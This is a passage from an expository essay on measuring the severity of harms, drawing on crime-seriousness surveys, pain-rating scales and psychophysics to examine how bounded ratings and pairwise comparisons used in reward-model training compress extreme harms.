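| Theft of $10 | 41.4 | 68.8 | 1.66 |
| Injury, treated by a doctor without a hospital stay | 162.5 | 265.4 | 1.63 |
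| Injury that puts the victim in hospital | 229.7 | 379.0 | 1.65 |
| Injury that kills the victim | 731.8 | 823.2 | 1.12 |

For the first three offences, people with the bounded scale used numbers about 1.65 times as high as people with the open scale did, which leaves the ratios between those offences intact. If they had done the same for the killing, its average would have been about 1,200, above the scale's maximum. So a death came out 3.2 times as serious as a hospital stay on the open scale but only 2.2 times as serious on the bounded one. Wolfgang and colleagues chose the open scale for the main survey partly for this reason.

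One death averaged 823 on the 1,000-point scale, so a bombing that kills 20 could average at most 1.2 times as much, even though 1,000 points is far more than annotators of language models usually get. This evidence is cleaner than the concave curves because both groups had the same instructions and differed only in whether their scale had a top. The comparison doesn't depend on whether either group's numbers were true ratios. Below the top, the two groups' scores were almost linearly related, unlike those from the 11-category scale. That suggests that a fine scale with ratio instructions can avoid most of the compression and still have a ceiling.

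### Whether people can report ratios

The argument that ordinary ratings compress severity, rather than cutting it off, assumes that people who call one thing "twice as serious" as another perceive it as twice as serious. Psychophysicists built a large research programme on this assumption but left it largely untested, as Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) point out.

People may report differences when an experimenter asks for ratios. Torgerson proposed in 1961 that people perceive only one relation between two stimuli and use it to answer both kinds of question. Suppose that four harms have perceived severities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A person using a rating scale would space them equally. When asked for ratios, the same person might turn the equal differences into equal ratios and answer 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The ratings would then be a logarithm of the magnitude estimates, which is the relation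 Torgerson had noticed. On this account, the relation arises because the magnitude estimates stretch the top of the range, not because the ratings compress it.

Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues tested these accounts by asking people to judge both the ratios and the differences between pairs of stimuli. A pair with perceived values of 1 and 2 has a larger ratio but a smaller difference than a pair with values of 10 and 12, so people who can judge both should put the pairs in opposite orders under the two instructions. In several experiments, Birnbaum found nearly the same order under both, as Torgerson's proposal predicts.

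Roger Shepard made a more general objection. An experimenter sees only the number $N$ that a person gives, which results from two unknown steps:

$$N = J(\psi(I)),$$

where $\psi$ turns the stimulus into a sensation and $J$ turns the sensation into a number. A power law for $N$ doesn't establish a power law for $\psi$. If sensation follows Fechner's logarithm, $\psi = a\ln I$, and people choose numbers exponentially, $J(\psi) = e^{\psi}$, then $N = e^{a\ln I} = I^a$, which is Stevens's law again. Norman Anderson went further and defended ratings as the better measure. He asked people to combine several pieces of information into one judgement, and argued that their ratings fit simple rules of adding and averaging in a way that magnitude estimates did not.

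Context also affects magnitude estimates. The psychologist E. C. Poulton catalogued how an experiment's design changes the exponent. A narrow range of stimuli can produce an exponent up to 1.6 times as large as a wide range does, and the position of the modulus also affects the exponent. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, had four groups judge the areas of triangles without a modulus and found that the estimates still depended on the conditions of judgement. Neighbouring cases therefore influence open-ended numbers too, as Parducci described for categories.

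Ellermeier and Faulhammer used loudness to test whether people take numbers literally. If people do, making a tone three times as loud and then making the result twice as loud should give the same loudness as making the original six times as loud. The results differed, but a weaker condition held, since doubling and then tripling matched tripling and then doubling. So people may have a consistent sense of ratio even though their "twice" isn't a ratio of two. The twofold gap between the stabbing and the bombing may then represent some other ratio, and nobody has worked out which.

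### Stevens's reply

Stevens's answer to doubts about numbers was to do without them. In cross-modality matching, a person adjusts one kind of stimulus until it seems as intense as another, for example by brightening a light to match a tone. If the power law holds for light intensity $L$ with exponent $a$ and for sound pressure $P$ with exponent $b$, then a match means $k_1L^a = k_2P^b$, and so

$$\log L = \frac{b}{a}\log P + \text{constant}.$$

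With exponents of 0.33 for brightness and 0.67 for loudness, $b/a$ is about 2, so each doubling of sound pressure should require about four times as much light to match it. Experimenters have found the predicted slopes for many pairs of senses, which is good evidence that the exponents don't just reflect people's habits in using numbers.

It does not answer Shepard, though. If both sensations are logarithmic, a match means $a\ln L + c_1 = b\ln P + c_2$, which gives a straight line with the same slope, $b/a$. Matches show which sensations are equal, and both laws predict the same matches.

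Milton Lodge, Bernard Tursky and colleagues applied the technique to crimes for Wolfgang's project. Forty students judged 30 crimes twice, once by giving numbers and once by drawing lines, with longer lines for graver crimes. If the two methods agree, the numbers should rise in proportion to line length, with an exponent of 1. The researchers reported 0.98 and declared the scale valid, but they had first adjusted the line lengths to bring the slope to its expected value. Before the adjustment the exponent was 1.6, which means that a crime with a line 10 times as long gets a number about 40 times as high. A second experiment, with 15 students, produced an exponent close to 1 without adjustment. In a fourth experiment, with ten students and only very grave crimes, the exponent was about 1.2 even after adjustment. The two methods gave crimes nearly the same order and relative spacing throughout,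 so the dispute is about the scale's overall range.

In that fourth experiment, the students also judged a bombing that kills 20 people to be only 12% to 15% more serious than one that kills a single person, whether they drew lines or gave numbers. The sample was only ten students, but their answers suggest that difficulty with large numbers is not the main reason that 20 deaths score so close to one death.

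### What carries over to ratings of harm

The experiments don't justify undoing compression by converting ratings of 1 to 5 into severities of 1 to 1,000 or more. They establish that category scales and magnitude estimation give different spacings, but which spacing is right remains disputed. A developer who converted the ratings would be treating one side's numbers as fact. The order of the ratings is much safer to use, since both methods mostly agree on it.

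The finding about ceilings does not depend on that choice. When people answered the same questions with and without an upper limit, the limit lowered their ratings of the gravest outcome relative to the others, while the milder outcomes kept their ratios. Annotators who rate harm from 1 to 5 have far fewer points to use than the people who had 1,000, but they are also rarely told to preserve ratios, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

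Removing a scale's maximum also causes problems. Jurors' dollar awards, which have no maximum, are very noisy, and pain researchers have used magnitude estimates to space the words on bounded scales rather than abandon the bounds. Even with no upper limit and many respondents, the American public rated a bombing that killed 20 people only twice as serious as a single fatal stabbing. If a developer wants twenty deaths to weigh twenty times as much as one, they will have to include the number of deaths directly in the training data, because people's judgments of seriousness do not follow that ratio.

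## What pain scales show about extremes

No instrument measures pain directly, so doctors rely on patients' ratings, almost always on a scale with a fixed maximum. Pain ratings therefore have much the same problem at the extreme as ratings of harm. Researchers can study the problem better with pain, because they can cause pain in controlled amounts and check whether the ratings change to match.

### Three scales

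On the numerical rating scale, patients choose a whole number from 0 to 10. Zero usually means "no pain", and 10 usually means something like "pain as bad as you can imagine". On the visual analogue scale, they mark a point on a line, usually 100 millimetres long, with a label at each end. The line allows finer distinctions than eleven numbers do, but it also has a fixed maximum.

The general labelled magnitude scale (gLMS) is also a line, with adjectives spaced unequally along it. Its top label covers every kind of sensation, including pain, blinding light and deafening noise. According to *One of the major challenges of masking the bitter taste in medications*, experimenters space the adjectives so that people's marks give results equivalent to magnitude estimation. *Profiling Individual Differences in Alcoholic Beverage Preference and Consumption* lists the numerical position of each adjective.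 Participants do not see these numbers. The last column shows where the same labels would fall if equally spaced.

| Label | Position on the gLMS | Position with equal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| No sensation | 0 | 0 |
| Barely detectable | 1.4 | 17 |
| Weak | 6 | 33 |
| Moderate | 17 | 50 |
| Strong | 34.7 | 67 |
| Very strong | 52.5 | 83 |
| Strongest imaginable sensation of any kind | 100 | 100 |

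Almost half of the general Labeled Magnitude Scale (gLMS) lies above "very strong", compared with a sixth of a line with the same labels spaced equally. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* describes a study in which Marlís González-Fernández and colleagues had 80 pain clinic patients rate their pain on both the gLMS and a visual analogue scale. Their pain averaged 4.35 out of 10 on the gLMS and 6.13 on the visual analogue scale, so the gLMS left them more room to report worsening pain. Some of that difference comes from the layout of the gLMS, which places "strong" only a third of the way up. The lower average doesn't show that patients used the extra room to distinguish between severe pains.

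### Why equal ratings can hide unequal pain

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk argues that people with different histories mean different things by the same rating. A woman who has just given birth may call her pain "very strong" and later say the same of a cup of tea, because she compares each with others of its kind. A scale that ends at "the worst pain imaginable" is also relative, since people compare their pain with the worst they can imagine.

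If people use such a scale in proportion, the rating is

$$r = 10 \times \frac{P}{P_{\max}},$$

where $P$ is the pain that a person feels and $P_{\max}$ is the worst pain that the person can imagine. Suppose that $P_{\max}$ is 100 units for a woman who has been through a difficult labour and 50 for a man who has never been in severe pain. When both answer 4, she feels 40 units of pain and he feels 20. Bartoshuk's own example is close to this: a mother who rates her pain at 4 is probably in more pain than a man who gives the same number.

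Bartoshuk found evidence for the argument by studying supertasters, who are born with more of the structures that hold taste buds. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Magnitude* describes how Bartoshuk asked supertasters and other people to rate the sweetness of a cola. Both groups put it slightly above the middle of the scale. Each group then adjusted a tone until it was as loud as the cola was sweet. The supertasters chose 90 decibels and the others chose 80. Ten decibels roughly doubles loudness, so the cola apparently tasted twice as sweet to the supertasters, although the ratings had shown no difference.

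This technique, called magnitude matching, assumes that the two groups hear alike. If supertasters also heard tones as louder, they would need less volume to match a taste, and the method would understate how much more intensely they taste. The dispute over whether "twice as loud" is a true ratio also applies to magnitude matching. But the groups chose different tones, which shows that equal ratings concealed a difference, whether or not that ratio is valid.

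Changing the label for 10 made little difference to pain ratings in one study, though Bartoshuk's argument might suggest that a better label would fix the scale. In *Pain as bad as you can imagine or extremely severe pain*, Tin, Austria and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 829 adults in chronic pain one of the two labels in the title as the meaning of 10. People who took the labels literally should have given higher numbers with "extremely severe pain", because it is a less extreme end point. Yet the averages differed by less than a quarter of a point on every question. Participants who considered themselves creative, and who might therefore imagine worse pains, did not respond differently to the two labels either.

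The new wording, "extremely severe pain", did make the ratings track related symptoms more closely. The correlation between worst recent pain and depression, for example, was 0.36 with that label and 0.27 with the other. So the label affected how consistently people used the scale, without noticeably changing the level of pain they assigned to each number. But few participants were near the top of the scale (their worst recent pain averaged about 6.4), so the trial can't show what a new label does for the most extreme cases.

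People's ratings also vary for reasons other than how they use the scale. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, gave 399 people laser pulses of the same energy, and individuals' average ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. People who gave higher ratings tended to show stronger responses in brain areas associated with pain, so some of the variation was probably in the pain itself. But the strongest correlations were around 0.4, which accounts for about 16% of the variation in ratings. The rest could come from differences in pain that the scanner missed or in where people put the top of the scale.

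### Cluster headache at the ceiling

Cluster headache causes attacks of pain around one eye that last from 15 minutes to three hours. *Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021) reports a survey in which 1,604 people with the condition rated the pain of an attack from 0 to 10. They also rated any other pains they had experienced from a list.

| Pain | Average rating |
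|---|---|
| Cluster headache | 9.7 |
| Labour | 7.2 |
| Pancreatitis | 7.0 |
| Kidney stones | 6.9 |

Each respondent rated their own pains, so the comparison partly avoids the problem Bartoshuk describes. It also illustrates her argument, because someone who reserves 10 for cluster headache has to rate labour lower, and women who have never had a cluster headache might well rate labour above 7.2.

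72% of respondents rated their attacks a 10. They had slightly more attacks a day and higher hopelessness scores than people who gave a 9 or less, so the rating did distinguish the two groups. But it can't show whose attacks were worse among the 1,157 people who gave a 10. Other evidence suggests that these attacks are far outside ordinary experience. *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache* reports that cluster headache drives 55% of patients to consider suicide. That figure also reflects how often the attacks return, up to eight times a day, so it doesn't measure the intensity of a single attack.

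The average pain rating for cluster headache is only about 35% higher than for labour. That makes it about 35% more painful only if every point on the scale stands for the same amount of pain.

### The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis

Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, argued that each point near the top of a pain scale stands for a far larger increase in intensity than a point lower down. He started from Weber's law, that people notice a change in a stimulus only when it exceeds a certain proportion of the original. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. One explanation is that the senses compress strong stimuli before people experience them. For pleasure and pain, Gómez-Emilsson prefers the explanation that the experience itself grows enormously and people are poor at judging differences between very intense experiences.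 If the senses compress the stimuli, a modest rating scale may describe the feeling quite well, but if he is right, it squeezes a huge range of feeling into a few points.

In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) turned this into a testable claim about valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. They propose that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people have such intense experiences often enough to matter in practice. The rival view, "constrained valence", is that the range is no more than tenfold or that anything beyond it is too rare to matter.

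They suggest five tests. Researchers could ask people how many times more intense their most extreme experience was than their mildest, and see whether most answers exceed 100. They could compare the gap between extreme and average experiences with the gap between average and mild ones. They could ask how much worse the worst experience was than the second worst. They could also check whether a heavy-tailed distribution fits people's answers better than a thin-tailed one. Finally, they could ask about the most and least intense experiences people can imagine.

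Their 2019 pilot survey on Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, used the comparison of worst with second worst and the test of distributions. They removed 13 responses that were probably from bots or careless participants, which left 97 respondents. Each described their most intense pains and pleasures, rated them on a slider from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, and wrote how many times more intense the top experience was than the second.

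The median answer was "twice" for both pain and pleasure. Of 65 respondents with usable answers about pain, 86% stated a larger ratio than their slider positions implied. For example, someone might place two pains at 10 and 9, a ratio of 1.1, but say the first was twice as bad. Three-quarters of respondents also placed their worst pain at 8.8 or higher, which left little room on the scale for anything worse.

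Gómez-Emilsson and Percy infer from this that the scale has a "kink". People may use it evenly up to about 8 for everyday experiences and then have too little space left for extreme ones. The space between 9 and 10 might cover another tenfold increase in intensity, or more. They suggest that analysts check whether their conclusions would hold if the range from 8 to 10 covered as much feeling as the range from 0 to 8.

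Their paper also cites the KIP scale for cluster headache, whose instructions define a 10 as ten times as intense as a 5. The table applies three such rules to the ratings of someone who gives labour a 7 and cluster headache a 10. The KIP calculation assumes that each point multiplies intensity by the same factor.

| How to read the scale | Cluster headache relative to labour |
|---|---|
| Every point is equal | 1.4 times as intense |
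| 8 to 10 covers as much as 0 to 8 | 2.3 times |
| A 10 is ten times a 5 | 4.0 times |

The ratings are the same in every row, and nothing in them favours one reading over the others.

The survey doesn't establish a hundredfold range. A worst pain of 10 and a second worst of 5 would also give a ratio of two, and both fit within the constrained view. To reach 100, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suppose similar steps continue down to the mildest experience. They say about six doublings would be enough, but six doublings give only 64, so it would take seven. They find that many steps plausible but did not ask respondents how many there were.

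The test of distributions is also weaker than it looks. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated people who remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, drawn from either a normal distribution or a lognormal one, which has a much heavier upper tail. The lognormal version came closer to the survey's ratios. But they had first rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the test compared the ratios' pattern but not their size. A few people who write "ten times" loosely would produce a long tail whatever they had felt.

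Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that respondents may exaggerate, misremember or struggle with numbers, and they took some care not to favour their own view. Respondents used the slider first, which could have nudged them towards stating small ratios, and the main analysis excluded eight answers that described especially dramatic differences. Even so, the mismatch between slider positions and stated ratios resembles the one between category ratings and magnitude estimates. Torgerson's objection applies here too. People may perceive a difference and express it as a ratio because they were asked for one.

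Another argument against the hypothesis comes from evolution. If intense feelings use more of the brain's energy, evolution should have made them just strong enough to prompt action. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many separate causes of pain may occasionally occur at once, and that a brain able to register them all would need far more capacity than it uses day to day. Neither argument is supported by measurements.

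### Paying people to feel pain again

Ratings from 0 to 10 have no shared unit, but money does. In *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether a price would measure pain better than the standard scales. They ran three preregistered experiments with 330 healthy participants in Zurich. Preregistered means that they published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

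Each participant received one painful stimulus on the forearm. In the first experiment, 109 people got an electric shock of either 5 or 10 volts. In the second, 115 people felt a probe at 48°C or 50°C for five seconds. In the third, all 106 people felt the hotter probe, but half had first worn an anaesthetic cream for 30 minutes and the other half a placebo cream. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which cream was which.

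Participants rated the pain on the numerical, visual analogue and labelled magnitude scales. They then chose repeatedly between 10 Swiss francs with no more pain and a larger sum with the same stimulus again, going through the choices once as an ordered list and once in random order. Someone who refused 17.50 francs with the pain but accepted 20 valued avoiding it at 10 francs, the difference between 20 francs and the 10 offered without pain. At the end, a computer picked one of the choices at random and the experimenters carried it out, so participants had a reason to answer honestly.

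Each effect size in the table is the difference between the two groups' averages relative to the spread of individual scores. A negative number means the group with the stronger stimulus or the placebo reported less pain.

| Measure | Electric shock | Heat | Analgesic cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, ordered list | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| Money, random order | 1.15 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Numerical rating scale | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.49 |
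| Visual analogue scale | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| Labelled magnitude scale | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.52 |

The amounts of money people asked for separated the groups far better every time. On the ordered list, people who got the stronger shock asked for 16.4 francs on average, compared with 5.6 for the weaker one. The averages were 18.1 and 4.5 francs for the two temperatures, and 20.7 and 5.2 for the placebo and the real cream.

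In the third experiment, people given the anaesthetic rated their pain higher than people given the placebo, at 67 versus 56 on the numerical scale when converted to run from 0 to 100. Garagnani and colleagues suspect that participants expected a real anaesthetic to remove the pain completely. When it still hurt, nearly all participants concluded that they had the placebo, and those with the real cream may have overstated their pain. Participants' choices about money did not show this reversal.

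The result is striking enough to need replication. Nobody in the placebo group asked for less than 15 francs on the ordered list, although participants in that experiment reported incomes from nothing to a million francs. People with such different incomes would be expected to put more varied prices on pain. In the shock experiment, people who gave higher numbers on the numerical scale tended to make lower marks on the labelled magnitude scale, with a correlation of −0.42, whereas in the heat experiment the correlation was 0.82. Two scales for the same pain should agree, so the effect size of 0.18 deserves little weight.

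The labelled magnitude scale also did not reserve its upper half for extreme pain. In the heat experiment, the hotter probe's average rating was 52.5 on this scale, where "very strong" is usually placed, and 53.6 on the numerical scale.

These experiments provide no direct evidence about extremes. Garagnani and colleagues deliberately used moderate pain, and every participant accepted the largest sum on offer. They found better discrimination between moderate pains, well below the top of the standard scales. With much worse pain, some people would refuse every offer, so the list of prices would also have a ceiling.

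### The case for trusting the numbers

A bounded scale could still be accurate over the range of pain doctors usually see. Myles and Urquhart (2005), in *The Linearity of the Visual Analogue Scale*, studied 22 patients in severe acute pain. The patients marked the scale, received painkillers, and marked it again when they felt their pain had halved. If the scale is linear, the second mark should be about half as high as the first. The clinical review *Acute Pain Management* concludes from this study and an earlier one that the visual analogue scale is linear for mild, moderate and severe pain after surgery.

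This supports ordinary clinical use, but it's a narrow test. A patient who has just said "half" may aim for half the line. Even if patients judged perfectly, halving a pain covers only a twofold range, so a scale could pass this test even if patients would rate two pains that differ tenfold as 10.

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) offers a broader defence of numerical ratings. It uses surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia for up to 34 years. People who reported lower satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move house, separate, leave their job or go to hospital, respectively, the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts such as income, education and marital status,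 though often by a small margin.

The relation was also close to a straight line, so a one-point drop in satisfaction went with about the same rise in the chance of leaving across most of the scale. Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people somehow choose their numbers as if they had a reliable internal scale.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang doubt that such numbers can support comparisons of averages. As Garagnani and colleagues summarise their objection, the ratings correspond to no objective measurement and nobody can compare them between people, which makes the results essentially meaningless. Behind this is a statistical argument that goes further than relabelling one category. Suppose that a group's pain ratings follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each extra point multiplies the true pain by $e^c$. The group's average pain is then proportional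 to

$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

A group whose pain ratings have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 has a higher average rating than a group with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. But if $c$ is above 2/3, so that each point at least roughly doubles the pain, the second group has the higher average pain. Its ratings are more spread out, so more of its members are near the top of the scale, where each point adds the most pain.

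Kaiser and Oswald's answer, in effect, is that people's actions can provide an outside check on the numbers. If each point down a satisfaction scale meant double the misery of the last, one might expect the chance of leaving to rise sharply at the bottom. It mostly doesn't, although they report that the line bends somewhat. A straight line fits best where most of the answers lie, between 7 and 10 in Germany and Australia. The evidence is thinnest at the miserable end of the scale, where a bend of the kind they describe makes each point count for more.

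Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, altogether reject the inference that a number measures something because it predicts outcomes. The number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would predict arthritis and heart disease, because fans of the band tend to be old, but it doesn't measure health. The comparison is a little unfair, since being dissatisfied with a job is a direct reason to leave it, while buying records doesn't cause arthritis. Still, a rating can predict an action well even if its steps don't represent equal differences in feeling.

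*A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close ratings are to cardinal instead of whether they are cardinal or ordinal. That seems the most useful question because the answer can differ along the scale. The evidence for roughly equal steps comes from ordinary dissatisfaction and from pain that has halved, while most people with cluster headache rate their pain at the top of the scale. An analyst can therefore learn very little from equal steps in the middle of a scale about how severe pain rated 10 can be.

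### Rating one's own pain and imagining someone else's harm

Annotators rate harms they only imagine, so they are more like people who judge someone else's pain than patients who rate their own. These observers' ratings also reach the ceiling. In *Veterinarians’ Perceptions of Farm Animal Pain and Views on Pain Management*, 42 of 101 vets gave 10 out of 10 to a difficult calving that requires intervention. Observers can also underestimate extreme pain. In *Do You Feel What I Feel*, fathers rated their chronically ill children's worst pain at 6.65 on average, while the children rated it at 7.67. Mothers' ratings were much closer to their children's.

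Vets have attended difficult calvings and parents live with their children, but an annotator who rates instructions for a nerve agent has usually neither felt nor seen anything comparable. Bartoshuk's argument therefore probably applies more strongly to the annotator's ratings. Garagnani and colleagues could let participants feel the pain before they named a price for it, but annotators can't be given a mass poisoning to experience before they rate it.

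The defence of bounded scales is also weaker for harm than for pain. One nervous system can presumably feel only so much, so a pain scale could in principle reach the worst pain a person can experience. But the severity of a harm also depends on how many people it affects, which can range from one to several billion.

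## What a choice between two answers says about intensity

A pairwise comparison has no highest value, so annotators never have to decide what the top of a scale stands for. But training must still turn these choices into rewards, which determine the size of the gap between any two answers.

### From choices to a reward gap

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such choices in 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

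$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Solving the formula for the gap gives $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of choices that go to $y_1$. The remaining choices go to the answer with the lower reward and are called reversals.

| Reward gap | Better answer wins | Reversals | One reversal in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2 choices |
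| 1 | 73% | 27% | 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 8 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.67% | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 22,000 |

The reward model learns by minimising the loss

$$L = -\sum \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won a comparison, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and the sum covers the whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

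These predictions depend only on the score gaps between answers to the same prompt, and those gaps are measured relative to how inconsistent annotators are. A gap of 2 on a question about medicines therefore means the same as a gap of 2 on a question about weapons only if annotators are equally inconsistent on both.

### A spelling error and a lethal instruction

Whitfill and Slocum describe two comparisons. In one, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. How often raters pick the worse answer depends on how hard the choice is. Both of these choices are easy, so the better answer wins nearly every time, and the Bradley–Terry model infers nearly the same reward gap for each.

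Reversals also have causes largely unrelated to severity. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the randomness in a choice to which person makes it. A reversal rate of 12% could then mean that about one person in eight firmly prefers the other answer, or that everybody finds the choice fairly close. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result showing that pairwise choices can't distinguish these cases, because when annotators differ, recovering the mix of their preferences requires rankings of at least three answers. A joke that divides people can therefore get a smaller gap than a spelling error, even if the joke does more damage.

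Careless clicks limit the gap that can be inferred between two answers. If annotators pick the wrong answer by accident 1% of the time, the worse answer will be chosen at least 1% of the time, and the inferred gap can't exceed $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. This limit is the same whether the worse answer contains a spelling error or helps with a weapon.

Even with perfectly careful annotators, reversals soon become too rare to count. The chance of 100 comparisons without a reversal is

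$$(1-0.0067)^{100} \approx 0.51$$

if the gap is 5, and about 0.995 if the gap is 10. An unbroken run of 100 wins is therefore only twice as likely under the larger gap, which is far too little evidence to tell them apart. It would take about 450 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing even one reversal at a gap of 5. Real datasets typically have one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out.

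### What training does when one answer always wins

If one answer beats another every time, the Bradley–Terry model fits best with an infinite gap between their scores, because widening the gap always lowers the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show this for a single pair. If the insult and the help with a weapon both lose every comparison with a harmless answer, both gaps should be infinite, and the data give no reason to make one larger than the other. In practice the gaps stay finite because developers stop training early or use regularisation, which discourages extreme values. Their final size therefore depends on those decisions as well as on the annotators.

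The loss also does less to widen the gap as the gap grows. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient, which sets the size and direction of each training update. One factor in the gradient has size $1-\sigma(d)$, which is also the model's predicted reversal rate. This factor falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.0067 at a gap of 5, so training barely widens a gap of 5.

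As a simplification, suppose that each comparison raises the gap $d$ between two answers by $1-\sigma(d)$ and that nothing else affects it. The gap then grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, reaching 5 after about 150 comparisons and 10 after about 22,000. The severity of the harm does not enter the calculation.

The updates also depend on how differently the model represents the two answers. Xie and colleagues compared pairs on which a reward model was equally wrong and found larger updates where its internal representations of the two answers were further apart. The answers in safety pairs tend to be far apart because one refuses and the other complies. Those in reasoning pairs are closer because a correct and an incorrect solution may differ in a single step.

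This produces large updates for many safety comparisons, but because the two answers' representations are far apart rather than because the harm is severe. Two answers about a medicine that differ only in the dose could have nearly identical representations, and the lethal one would then get a weak correction. Xie and colleagues divide each update by the distance between the representations, which raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by more than five percentage points in some tests. This would strengthen the correction for the lethal dose, but it would do the same for a harmless error that is just as hard to distinguish from the right answer.

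### What ordinal comparisons cannot settle

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always pick the model a developer most prefers. This limit applies to all such training methods, not only to those that use the Bradley–Terry model.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose that training can produce either model A or model B, which differ only in how they answer one question about medicines and one about a weapon. A's better answer about medicines prevents one death each time, and B's better answer about the weapon prevents 3,000. Two developers agree on all of this but expect different users. One expects both questions equally often, and the other expects 10,000 medicine questions for every weapon question. The table shows how many deaths each better answer prevents per weapon question.

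| | A's better answer about medicines | B's better answer about the weapon | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who expects both equally often | 1 | 3,000 | B |
| Developer who expects mostly medicines | 10,000 | 3,000 | A |
| Comparison data for either developer | A wins | B wins | not determined |

The two developers would collect identical data, because they agree on which answer is better for each prompt. An algorithm given identical data picks the same model for both, so it fails one of them. More comparisons don't help, since they would also come out the same for both.

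The theorem covers every possible preference over models, including that of a developer who minds spelling errors more than deaths. An algorithm with a built-in rule that deaths matter more than spelling could serve every sensible developer well on that trade-off, but the rule would come from the algorithm's designer rather than from the comparisons. The theorem therefore shows what comparison data can't guarantee, but not how often training goes wrong.

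Whitfill and Slocum also assume a real trade-off. If training could produce a model that gives the better answer to both prompts, both developers would choose it. In one training run, the loss on 27 of 100 validation examples ended higher than it began, which suggests that improving a model on some prompts does make it worse on others. However, a higher loss doesn't always mean a worse answer.

Two more assumptions are that annotators compare only answers to the same prompt and that they always choose the answer the developer prefers. Comparing answers across prompts would help with one-for-one trades, because an annotator could say directly that the help with a weapon is worse than the deadly advice. The comparison still wouldn't show how much worse it is.

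Choices between gambles could show how much worse one harm is than another. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that such choices determine rewards except for their zero point and unit, as long as people choose the gamble with the higher average reward. Under that assumption, someone who would accept one certain death to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of 3,000 deaths considers 3,000 deaths more than 1,000 times as bad as one.

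### How comparisons can still reveal strength

Whitfill and Slocum's proof also allows a developer's preferences on one prompt to be unrelated to those on another. A real reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so a comparison on one affects its scores on others. Comparisons can therefore reveal how strong a preference is, even without noise. Suppose annotators prefer an answer with the right dose and ten spelling errors to a perfectly spelled answer with a lethal dose. If the penalties for errors add up, the lethal dose must carry a larger penalty than ten spelling errors, and we can infer this without asking annotators to report an intensity.

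*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training learns the strength of preferences in several ways. A network tends to give similar answers similar rewards, which constrains the reward gaps between answers that annotators never compared. Each answer also gets a single reward, so the gaps must be consistent with each other. Finally, the loss favours accurate predictions of how often people choose each answer, and those predictions depend on the gaps.

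Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with simulated items whose true values they knew. They trained a small network only on choices, and the gaps it predicted between items correlated with the true gaps. The correlation was clearly above zero in every condition, including one where the simulated choices contained no errors. They still describe the information about gap size in choices as potentially weak and noisy, and their own method, which also uses signals of preference strength such as response time, recovered the gaps better. Because the correlation covers all the items, the network could still make large errors on a few extreme ones.

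Annotators' mistakes also carry information about how strongly they prefer one answer. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal the sizes of reward differences, while comparisons without noise reveal little more than the order of the rewards. An annotator who never errs thus conveys less about strength than one who errs more often when the choice is close. But the result requires unlimited comparisons and exactly the right kind of noise, and real annotators' errors may not follow that pattern. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people's choices in a simulated driving task fitted an assumed model more closely when the researchers trained them to follow it. Rewording the question also helped in some cases. The study compared assumptions about what people value in a route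 rather than about the form of the noise, but it shows that how well choices fit a model depends partly on how developers ask for them.

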